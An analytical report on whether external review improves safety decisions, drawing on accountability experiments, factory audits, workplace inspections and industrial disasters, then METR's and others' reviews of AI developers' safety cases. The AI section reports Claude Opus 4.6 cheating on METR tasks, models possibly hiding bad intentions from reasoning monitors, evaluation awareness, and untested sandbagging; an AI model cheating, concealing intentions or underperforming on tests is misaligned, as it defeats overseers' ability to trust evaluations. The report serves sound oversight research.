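Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) brought together 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016 in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour, but warned that the results don't always transfer to public administration. According to Schillemans, the most common effect was that people took longer to decide. About 83% of the studies took place in a laboratory and 73% used students, and the effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals.

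The number of favourable results may also be misleading, because Aleksovska and colleagues searched mainly for published articles and books. If researchers were less likely to publish experiments in which accountability had no effect, the review would make accountability look more effective than it is.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found no significant overall difference between process and outcome accountability. Process accountability was better in the three experiments with simpler tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations (a large difference), while outcome accountability was better in the six with more complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations (a moderate difference).

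This agrees with de Langhe and colleagues about simple tasks and with the forecasting tournament about complex ones, but both studies are among the nine, so the agreement is not independent. The results also varied widely within each group of tasks, and only three experiments involved simple ones. The data also seem to contain an error. Sharon and colleagues list the same two group sizes, 207 and 215, for the forecasting tournament and for an unrelated computer simulation, and the group sizes they list add up to 1,362 people, although they report a total of 1,080. The meta-analysis is therefore a reason to doubt that process accountability is always better, but its exact figures deserve little weight.

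One of the best-known arguments for process accountability has also become weaker. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action, while outcome accountability made them more likely to. This would be an important benefit for a developer that has spent heavily on training a model and then finds that it may be dangerous. But FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, records the one attempt to replicate the experiment as a failure. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could but did not find the same effects, so they ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. The failed replication does not rule out the effect, but it leaves too much doubt to rely on process accountability to make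 a company abandon an expensive model.

### From individuals to organisations

Most of these experiments tested one person making one judgement. A safety decision at an AI company may involve dozens of people over several months, and the people who answer to the reviewer may not be the ones who run the tests or approve the release. Accountability can weaken as it passes between them. An executive who expects hard questions might ask the staff for better evidence, or only for a more reassuring summary.

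Schillemans makes a similar point about regulators: an agency's annual report has little connection to any individual official's judgement of a case. He recommends that officials explain individual judgements to their peers or to outside experts. At an AI developer, the researcher who chose a test would explain the choice to a reviewer. A risk report that covers several models and is written in the whole company's name puts much less pressure on that researcher.

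Results from real organisations are mixed. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (*Psychological Science*, 2026) studied 3,266 managers at one company who rated 17,149 employees. It found no evidence that accountability narrowed the gap in ratings between white employees and employees from racial minorities. The researchers doubt that a small sample or inattentive managers explain the result. Rating colleagues is very different from safety testing, but the study is a good reason not to assume that an effect found in a laboratory will also occur in a workplace.

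Laboratory studies had found few benefits from outcome accountability, but the results in American schools were more positive. From 2002, a federal law penalised schools whose pupils did badly in tests. According to Gill and colleagues, most field studies found that this kind of testing improved results in at least some schools, age groups and subjects. Many schools also spent less time on subjects that the tests didn't cover, and in extreme cases staff cheated.

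Organisations also have more ways than individuals to look good without doing better. Tetlock and Mellers describe how the food company H. J. Heinz paid managers a bonus only if their division's earnings rose from the previous year. Managers produced steady growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying in advance for services they had not yet received, which cost the company money. An AI developer that had to report how often its safety predictions came true could similarly improve its record by adding many easy predictions.

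On the other hand, an organisation can benefit from accountability in ways an individual can't. If process accountability makes explanations more useful to others, the benefit could grow with the number of people who need to understand a decision. Companies can also have one team make the case for releasing a model and another team, not already committed to releasing it, look for reasons to delay.

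The experiments are a better guide to how to design a review than to how much it will help. People in companies also defend what they have already said and tell powerful audiences what they want to hear, so a review that encourages these habits is unlikely to work well. But an improvement measured in students is not a reliable estimate of how much a company's safety decisions would improve.

### How AI reviews compare with the helpful conditions

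Seidenfeld drew on this research to identify four conditions under which review improves decisions. The table compares his four conditions with the experimental evidence and with what AI reviews usually provide.

| Helpful condition | Evidence from experiments | What AI reviews usually provide |
|---|---|---|
| People know about the review before they commit themselves | Good: in the Mr Grey experiment, accountability helped only people who knew about it in advance | Varies: OpenAI could still run more tests during the gpt-oss review, but METR's formal review of Anthropic's risk report began after the release of Opus 4.6 |
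| They see the reviewer as legitimate | Limited: people may resist accountability that they consider illegitimate | Probably, since developers mostly invite their reviewers, but the staff may disagree with the executives |
| They don't know the reviewer's views | Good: people shift towards views they know, and Brown found a similar tendency among professionals | Only partly: reviewers such as METR publish their methods and criticisms, so developers can guess what will worry them |
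| The reviewer focuses on the process | Mixed: it can improve calibration and explanations, but often not accuracy | Usually: the gpt-oss reviewers examined OpenAI's method, and METR did not assess the decision to release |

A review that starts late can still meet the first condition, if the company promised it before its researchers designed their first test.

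## What external review has done for safety in other industries

Some of the best evidence about external review comes from polluting factories and dangerous workplaces. Pollution and injuries happen often enough that researchers can compare companies that faced different kinds of review. Safety cases are harder to study because they are meant to prevent rare disasters, and much of the evidence about them comes from investigations of failures.

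### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. A private auditor visits three times a year to measure what the factory releases into the air and water. Traditionally, the factory chose the auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a typical plant cost closer to 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

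In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half to follow new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers returned without warning to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

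Under the old rules, the audits were almost useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. The table covers all the pollutants.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
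| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit when engineers checked | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really exceeded it | 34% | 8% |

The last row is a rough calculation from the other two and assumes that auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty. Under the old rules, about 44% of readings actually exceeded the limit, so a favourable report lowered the regulator's best estimate of the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 44% to 34%. Under the new rules, a favourable report lowered that estimate from about 38% to 8%.

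In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and these firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution, but the new rules changed whether they benefited from reporting it honestly.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but made such threats more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

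This experiment is strong evidence for the deterrence view, although information was also essential. The new incentives made auditors more honest, the regulator learned from their reports which plants were dirty, and fear of penalties probably led those plants to clean up. The experiment cannot rule out that some managers also learned for the first time how much they were polluting.

The study has other weaknesses. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. The fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.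 Two years may also be too short for auditors and the engineers checking them to start colluding.

Simply doing more reviews achieved much less. In a parallel experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, had the regulator's own inspectors visit randomly chosen plants twice as often. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator already concentrated on the plants it suspected, visiting some as often as ten times a year while half of all plants received less than one visit. Using a mathematical model, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose for itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. Even so, they found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting.

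### Random workplace inspections

The effect of workplace inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit workplaces that have had accidents or complaints. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so an inspection can look effective even if it did nothing. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some companies in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which let researchers avoid this problem.

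*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected companies with 409 similar companies in the same industries and regions. It counted injuries using insurance claims because inspectors often make companies keep better safety records, which can make injuries appear to rise. Inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries than expected without an inspection, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years.

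In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) called this kind of randomised design the "gold standard" for evaluation, but the US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate. The regulator chose the inspected companies at random, but the researchers did not have the full list it drew them from, so they built a comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a company on their list. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

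Inspections caused no detectable harm to business, but the estimate is imprecise. The best estimate is that sales rose by 0.2%, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

A larger study examined inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in much of the United States. OSHA listed workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average and chose by lottery which to inspect. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, though the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

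The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger reduction of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Unlike the 9%, the 3% figure includes chosen workplaces that inspectors never visited and doesn't adjust for the 24% of unchosen workplaces that they inspected later. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the 9% estimate implies a cost of about $1,400 per serious injury prevented. Arnold Ventures' more cautious estimate of 0.8 injuries per inspection implies about $4,250. Neither cost includes what companies spent to make their workplaces safer.

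*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies of injuries, including both of these, and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (plausible range 3% to 43%). Most of the studies were not randomised. Almost all the variation in their results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular inspection programme. The two newest studies alone suggest a reduction of 11%.

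Random inspections clearly can prevent injuries, but how they do so is less clear. Levine suggests that an employer might fix a violation, learn something from the inspector or become more aware of safety. The last two explanations fit the reasoning view. The first fits it less clearly, because an employer might fix a violation either to avoid a penalty or because nobody had noticed it before.

### Inspecting the auditors

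The engineers who repeated measurements in Gujarat were checking the reviewers' work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced a similar check in American accounting by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and identify places where the auditors did not gather enough evidence for their conclusions. Any criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The board can fine auditors or ban them from auditing listed companies.

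DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied auditors' warnings to investors about serious weaknesses in companies' controls over financial reporting. When PCAOB inspectors had found more faults in a firm's audits of these controls, the firm then issued more warnings. The additional warnings went to companies that did have errors in their accounts, which suggests that the auditors had become better at finding problems and were not just trying to look tough.

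Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares auditors that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could inspect with auditors it could not. The board is supposed to inspect every firm that audits a company listed in the United States, but some foreign governments, including China's, did not let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux found that the auditors open to inspection did better work. They were more willing to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. However, countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits.

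*Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) also found that inspections of foreign auditors improved the quality of their clients' accounts. But it found no evidence that the better accounts in themselves changed how the clients invested.

DeFond and Lennox note that auditors harshly criticised the inspections as ineffective, and that earlier research had found little evidence that they improved American audits. A later commentary, *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, concludes that most of the evidence now favours inspections. However, researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they rely on signs such as the number of warnings.

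Both information and incentives probably helped the audit firms improve. An inspector can show auditors exactly which evidence they failed to collect, which fits the finding that firms improved in the area inspectors had criticised. The firms also knew that inspectors would return and could punish them.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer had added part of the hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment about ten years later, so the danger had existed for many years.

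Britain had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. The defence company BAE Systems wrote most of the Nimrod's safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence completed it in 2005. QinetiQ, another defence company, acted as independent adviser, so on paper the process was careful and had an outside check.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the RAF Nimrod crash. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, often with only a vague note that they needed more work. At a 2004 meeting, its staff gave officials and QinetiQ the impression that they had finished the job. According to a news report, *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, the misleading impression concerned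 the hot-air pipes in particular.

QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports, but Haddon-Cave found that it endorsed the work without reading them. Another warning came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on a different Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, but nobody reopened the safety case in response.

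The Nimrod safety case failed partly because many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe after over 30 years of flying, so they treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. BAE also wanted to finish the job on time, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had little to gain from objecting and delaying it.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about what could go wrong.

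### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is more fundamental than bad management. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) and related work, she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it is not. A reviewer who starts by reading their argument may adopt the same way of thinking. She would prefer engineers to begin by asking how the system could cause harm and then design it to prevent that harm.

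Nimrod fits this argument well. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safer. But Nimrod's safety case was so badly done that it is a poor test of safety cases in general. BAE's staff had recorded many hazards as unresolved, so the immediate problem was that they didn't finish the analysis and the people checking it didn't notice.

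Other engineers doubt that safety cases are especially prone to this bias. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American authorities do not suffer from it just as badly. A contributor to another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew companies that had submitted the same arguments about the same equipment under both systems, and saw no difference in how assessors approached them. A participant in that thread also pointed out that a safety argument "full of holes" does not prove that the system is dangerous. But a regulator who has to decide before the system goes into use has little other evidence.

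Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support the use of safety cases and reject some of the criticism, such as the claim that engineers only write them at the end of a project. However, they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously and acknowledge that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth the cost. Leveson's explanation of the danger is plausible and matches the laboratory evidence that people defend positions they have already taken, but no good field study shows that companies using her alternative have fewer accidents.

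### British offshore oil after Piper Alpha

The British offshore oil industry has used safety cases for longer than most industries. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. A public inquiry recommended requiring operators to write a safety case for every installation, and regulations requiring this followed in 1992. In the safety case, the operator has to identify what could cause a major accident and explain how it will control the danger. It cannot run the installation unless the regulator accepts the case.

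External review gives operators both information and an incentive. They have to study fires and explosions that they might otherwise have ignored, and they could lose their right to operate if they don't study them properly.

Oil and gas leaks, which can cause explosions, became less common in the following decades. It is hard to know how much of this was due to safety cases. The national database of leaks began in October 1992, at about the same time as the new regulations, so there is no comparable earlier record. Every operator had to comply, so there is no comparison group. Offshore regulation had also changed in other ways. The government had moved responsibility for offshore safety from the department that promoted oil production to the Health and Safety Executive, and a separate 1989 rule had already required emergency valves on pipelines.

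International comparisons have similar problems. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill reported that, from 2004 to 2009, the death rate in offshore oil and gas was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. This is some evidence that the European approach helped, but the European figure includes Norway, which holds companies responsible for meeting safety goals without using the British system of safety cases. In addition, most offshore deaths come from falls, machinery and other individual accidents, whereas safety cases deal mainly with disasters.

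Interviews and surveys can show whether managers found it useful to write a safety case, but not whether doing so prevented another disaster like Piper Alpha. Inspections are more informative. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, examined about 100 offshore installations and found that many companies were not maintaining safety-critical equipment properly, even though it had accepted safety cases for these installations. A safety case does little to protect the crew if the equipment it relies on, such as a fire pump, doesn't work.

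The British record is therefore consistent with either a large or a fairly small benefit. It is stronger evidence that an industry can operate under such a system for decades, and that reviewers still need to inspect the equipment.

### Boeing's review of its own aircraft

Ladkin's example of the engineers who approve aircraft designs looks less reassuring after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. The FAA has far too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the unit of about 1,500 people that did this.

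In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time. Boeing had designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 extended it to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, about four times as far. The FAA left much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and the FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not know how powerful the system had become.

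People inside Boeing had noticed signs of danger. According to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". In 2015 a Boeing employee who worked on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause a problem. Neither concern led Boeing to change the design before the crashes.

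Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX, so managers had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines.

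Delegation has advantages. Boeing's engineers know more about its planes than any outsider, and flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers. But the FAA depended on people who answered to Boeing to tell it what was wrong. In 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

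The case is also hard to explain on a simple version of the deterrence view. The crashes led regulators to ground the MAX for about 20 months and cost Boeing around $20 billion. A sensible executive who expected such a loss would have paid for a second sensor, but the threat did not deter Boeing's managers because they apparently did not believe that the plane would crash. They needed someone who could recognise the danger and make them listen.

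### Penalties, advice and attention

Studies of workplace inspections provide the most direct comparison between the reasoning and deterrence views, because only some inspections lead to penalties. The results at first seem to strongly favor deterrence. The Institute for Work & Health's *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries* describes a review of 43 studies of ways to encourage workplace safety. The review found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and equally strong evidence that inspections without them do not. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) also found no effect from inspections without penalties.

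Comparing inspections that led to penalties with those that didn't does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Inspectors impose penalties when they find serious hazards, so penalized workplaces also learn more from the inspection and have more to fix, while an inspection that finds nothing wrong cannot prevent many accidents. To separate the two effects, a regulator would have to find the same hazards at two groups of workplaces and randomly fine only one group. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* that the effect of fines was uncertain and that the evidence was of low or very low quality.

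Advice may also improve safety. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *OSHA Enforcement Activity Reduces Claims Incidence Rate* (2014) reports that one group of injury claims fell 20% after inspections that led to citations. Claims also fell at businesses that had asked for a consultation visit, though those businesses may already have been planning to improve. Schubert and colleagues describe an American study in which combining inspections with consultation visits seemed to reduce deaths more than inspections alone, while higher average penalties did not seem to reduce them.

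Mendeloff and Gray (2005) offer an explanation that combines the two views. They suggest that managers deal with one problem at a time, and that an inspection moves safety up their list. This is close to Bamberger's idea of regulating attention. Economists, by contrast, usually assume that a company has already weighed the costs and benefits of safety, so an inspection can change its behaviour only by changing the costs. If Mendeloff and Gray are right, a fine could matter partly because it is hard to ignore, even if the company can easily afford it.

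Companies don't seem to reliably apply the lessons of an inspection at their other sites. Schubert and colleagues cite a study of OSHA data in which inspecting one site did not necessarily make the company's other sites safer. In another study, companies caught breaking the rules in one American state later broke fewer rules there but more in other states. That looks more like avoiding punishment than learning, although companies are also bad at passing on what they know, as Bamberger argued.

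The field evidence supports the deterrence view more than the laboratory experiments did. In Gujarat, auditors who already knew how to report accurately did so much more often once they had a financial incentive, and plants responded mainly where penalties were likely. But the penalties could work only because someone was measuring the right thing. For familiar hazards such as smoke and unguarded machinery, a regulator can specify what to measure and punish those who fall short. The reasoning view has the better case in the Nimrod and 737 MAX disasters, where the people in charge had failed to recognise the dangers or had explained them away. A penalty could have made them look harder, but somebody still had to ask about the Nimrod's hot pipe and the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor.

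## What reviews of AI developers' safety cases have changed so far

Nobody has run an experiment on AI developers like the one on factory audits in Gujarat. The evidence is about ten published reviews and tests, most of them by METR. Outsiders test models much more often than they review a developer's argument. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models that METR has tested since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developers. METR has published only five reviews, four of Anthropic's risk reports and one of OpenAI's methods.

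A review could lead a developer to reword its argument, gather or correct evidence, strengthen its safeguards, or change a decision about training, using or releasing a model. The table shows which of these changes followed each review. "None reported" means the published accounts describe no such change, and "possibly" marks a change that came after a review but that no published account attributes to the review.

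| What outsiders examined | Text | Evidence | Safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss (2025) | Yes | Yes: a corrected test and new training data | No | None reported |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Yes | Yes: a corrected answer about training | Possibly, for later models | None reported |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Yes | Yes, but much of it private | Possibly: wider monitoring | None reported |
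| Google DeepMind's scheming safety case (April 2026) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic's argument on automated research (May 2026) | Corrections expected | Possibly: new measurements | None reported | None reported |
| AI agents inside four developers (2026) | Not applicable | New evidence from METR | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents (2026) | Not applicable | New evidence from the reviewers | Yes, according to OpenAI | None reported |
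| Anthropic's later argument on automated research (November 2026) | None reported | New evidence from METR | None reported | Possibly: a safety threshold declared met |
| Products tested by government institutes | Not applicable | New evidence from the testers | Yes: fixes before release | None reported |

### Changes to arguments and evidence

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations that OpenAI received before it released gpt-oss, and marked six of them as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which models repair faulty laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, was close to the company's "High" danger level and had outscored experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. An error in ProtocolQA could therefore have affected how OpenAI classified its next model. METR asked for extra checks on the test, which turned out to have overstated models' capabilities.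 OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on drawing out the model's dangerous abilities, two of six on additional tests, and one of three requests for information. OpenAI did not adopt the one safeguard METR suggested. The two organisations may have disagreed about the last of the urgent items, which METR regarded as only partly addressed.

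That item was a request for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process". It mentioned its undisclosed internal thresholds only after it had published its paper and METR had raised the point again. OpenAI was therefore more willing to strengthen its simulated attack than to reveal what result would count as "High".

A reviewer can correct a developer's evidence with a single question. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by secretly weakening safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. METR first sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, one of which concerned the reasoning a model writes out while it works on a problem. Developers read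 this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to omit them while still having them.

Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had also recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure of this kind, and noted that Anthropic had suggested steps toward this for future models.

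This is the best example so far of a review working as the reasoning view predicts. Anthropic had access to the relevant facts but did not look at them closely enough until an outsider asked. METR could not have fined the company for a wrong answer, though it could have published its doubts. METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, but it thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal a model with hidden intentions.

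Between the first draft of METR's review and the final version, the number of significant issues fell from six to three and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine. Some of the remaining issues were new, so more of the original ones disappeared than the totals show. METR calls an issue "significant" if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain without overturning the report's main conclusion. It found no "critical" issues, which would have made it disagree with that conclusion.

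The same pattern appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and sent a draft review on 25 February 2026. Anthropic returned a revised report six days later, and METR removed six minor issues and two of the eight significant ones from its review.

One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic had attributed the risk of harmful goals mainly to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR pointed out that such goals could also come from other stages. The other issue was that Anthropic had not explained clearly enough which capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

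Anthropic could clarify its argument in a week, but rewriting could not fix most of the remaining issues, and new experiments would have taken longer. METR expected models to recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, so good behaviour in those tests was weak evidence unless Anthropic also studied evaluation awareness. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. The cheating made METR suspect that Anthropic's assessment had missed other misbehaviour.

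Some of the useful evidence METR received was not in the report. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. In private correspondence, it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had checked those for anything more worrying. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out suspicious tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in the other experiments.

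The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case took roughly four person-months and had no visible effect on the company. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before they started and could comment on their draft near the end, but the reviewers and the company had little other contact.

Besides finding counterexamples such as the CrowdStrike failure, the reviewers assessed how well DeepMind's tests supported its claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* concludes that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that matters for safety, that the model would lack such stealth in real use. The reviewers also point out that DeepMind had not shown that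 the model was trying its best on the tests.

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case report no change to it. They write that with closer contact, they might have rejected it early and asked for the missing information before spending more time. METR's reviewers had that kind of contact with Anthropic, through a shared Slack channel, while both sides were still revising their documents. This suggests that contact with the developer matters more for getting revisions than the hours reviewers spend, though the comparison covers only two companies. DeepMind may also have had less reason to revise a research paper than Anthropic had to revise a report on models its customers were using.

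### A survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument on automated research is the clearest case of a reviewer accepting a developer's conclusion but rejecting its evidence. The argument addressed the worry that a model able to do researchers' jobs might speed up dangerous work in any field, including the development of more powerful AI.

Anthropic had tests for this ability, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they could no longer show what it could not do, so the company relied on its survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could reach the level of an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

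Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest answer, a probability below 50%. Three thought it likely that the model could reach this level, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection.

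METR had already seen this survey in its March review, because Anthropic's sabotage report also relied on it. METR objected to the summary's wording then, but believed that all five people had changed their answers. During the later review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It would have been accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

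METR also objected to the survey itself. Anthropic told staff in the opening line that it would use the survey to help rule a higher danger level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with software developers.

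A rough calculation shows that Anthropic's case depended on both the follow-up messages and an assumption about what people meant by "below 50%". Suppose the 11 people who chose the lowest answer all had 5% in mind, the three who said "likely" meant 60%, and the two who said "already possible" meant 90%. The average of the original answers would be 26%, or 50% if the 11 had 40% in mind. Both averages are much too high to support a claim of very low risk. After the follow-up, the average among the 15 people who answered could be anywhere from 0% to just under 50%, depending on what they meant by "below 50%".

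Even with a better survey, the argument would have had two gaps. First, Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could speed up research dramatically before then. For example, models might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Second, Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that models would automate it first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence from fields such as biology.

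METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft of its review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected. Anthropic was going to acknowledge the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools. These corrections removed one significant issue and one minor one, but did not address the size of the survey, the lowest answer or the gaps in the argument.

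METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report because of evidence from outside the report, but called the report's own evidence "inadequate to establish this". That criticism is the most useful part of the review, because the same survey might produce the same reassuring summary about the next, more capable model, when the conclusion could be wrong.

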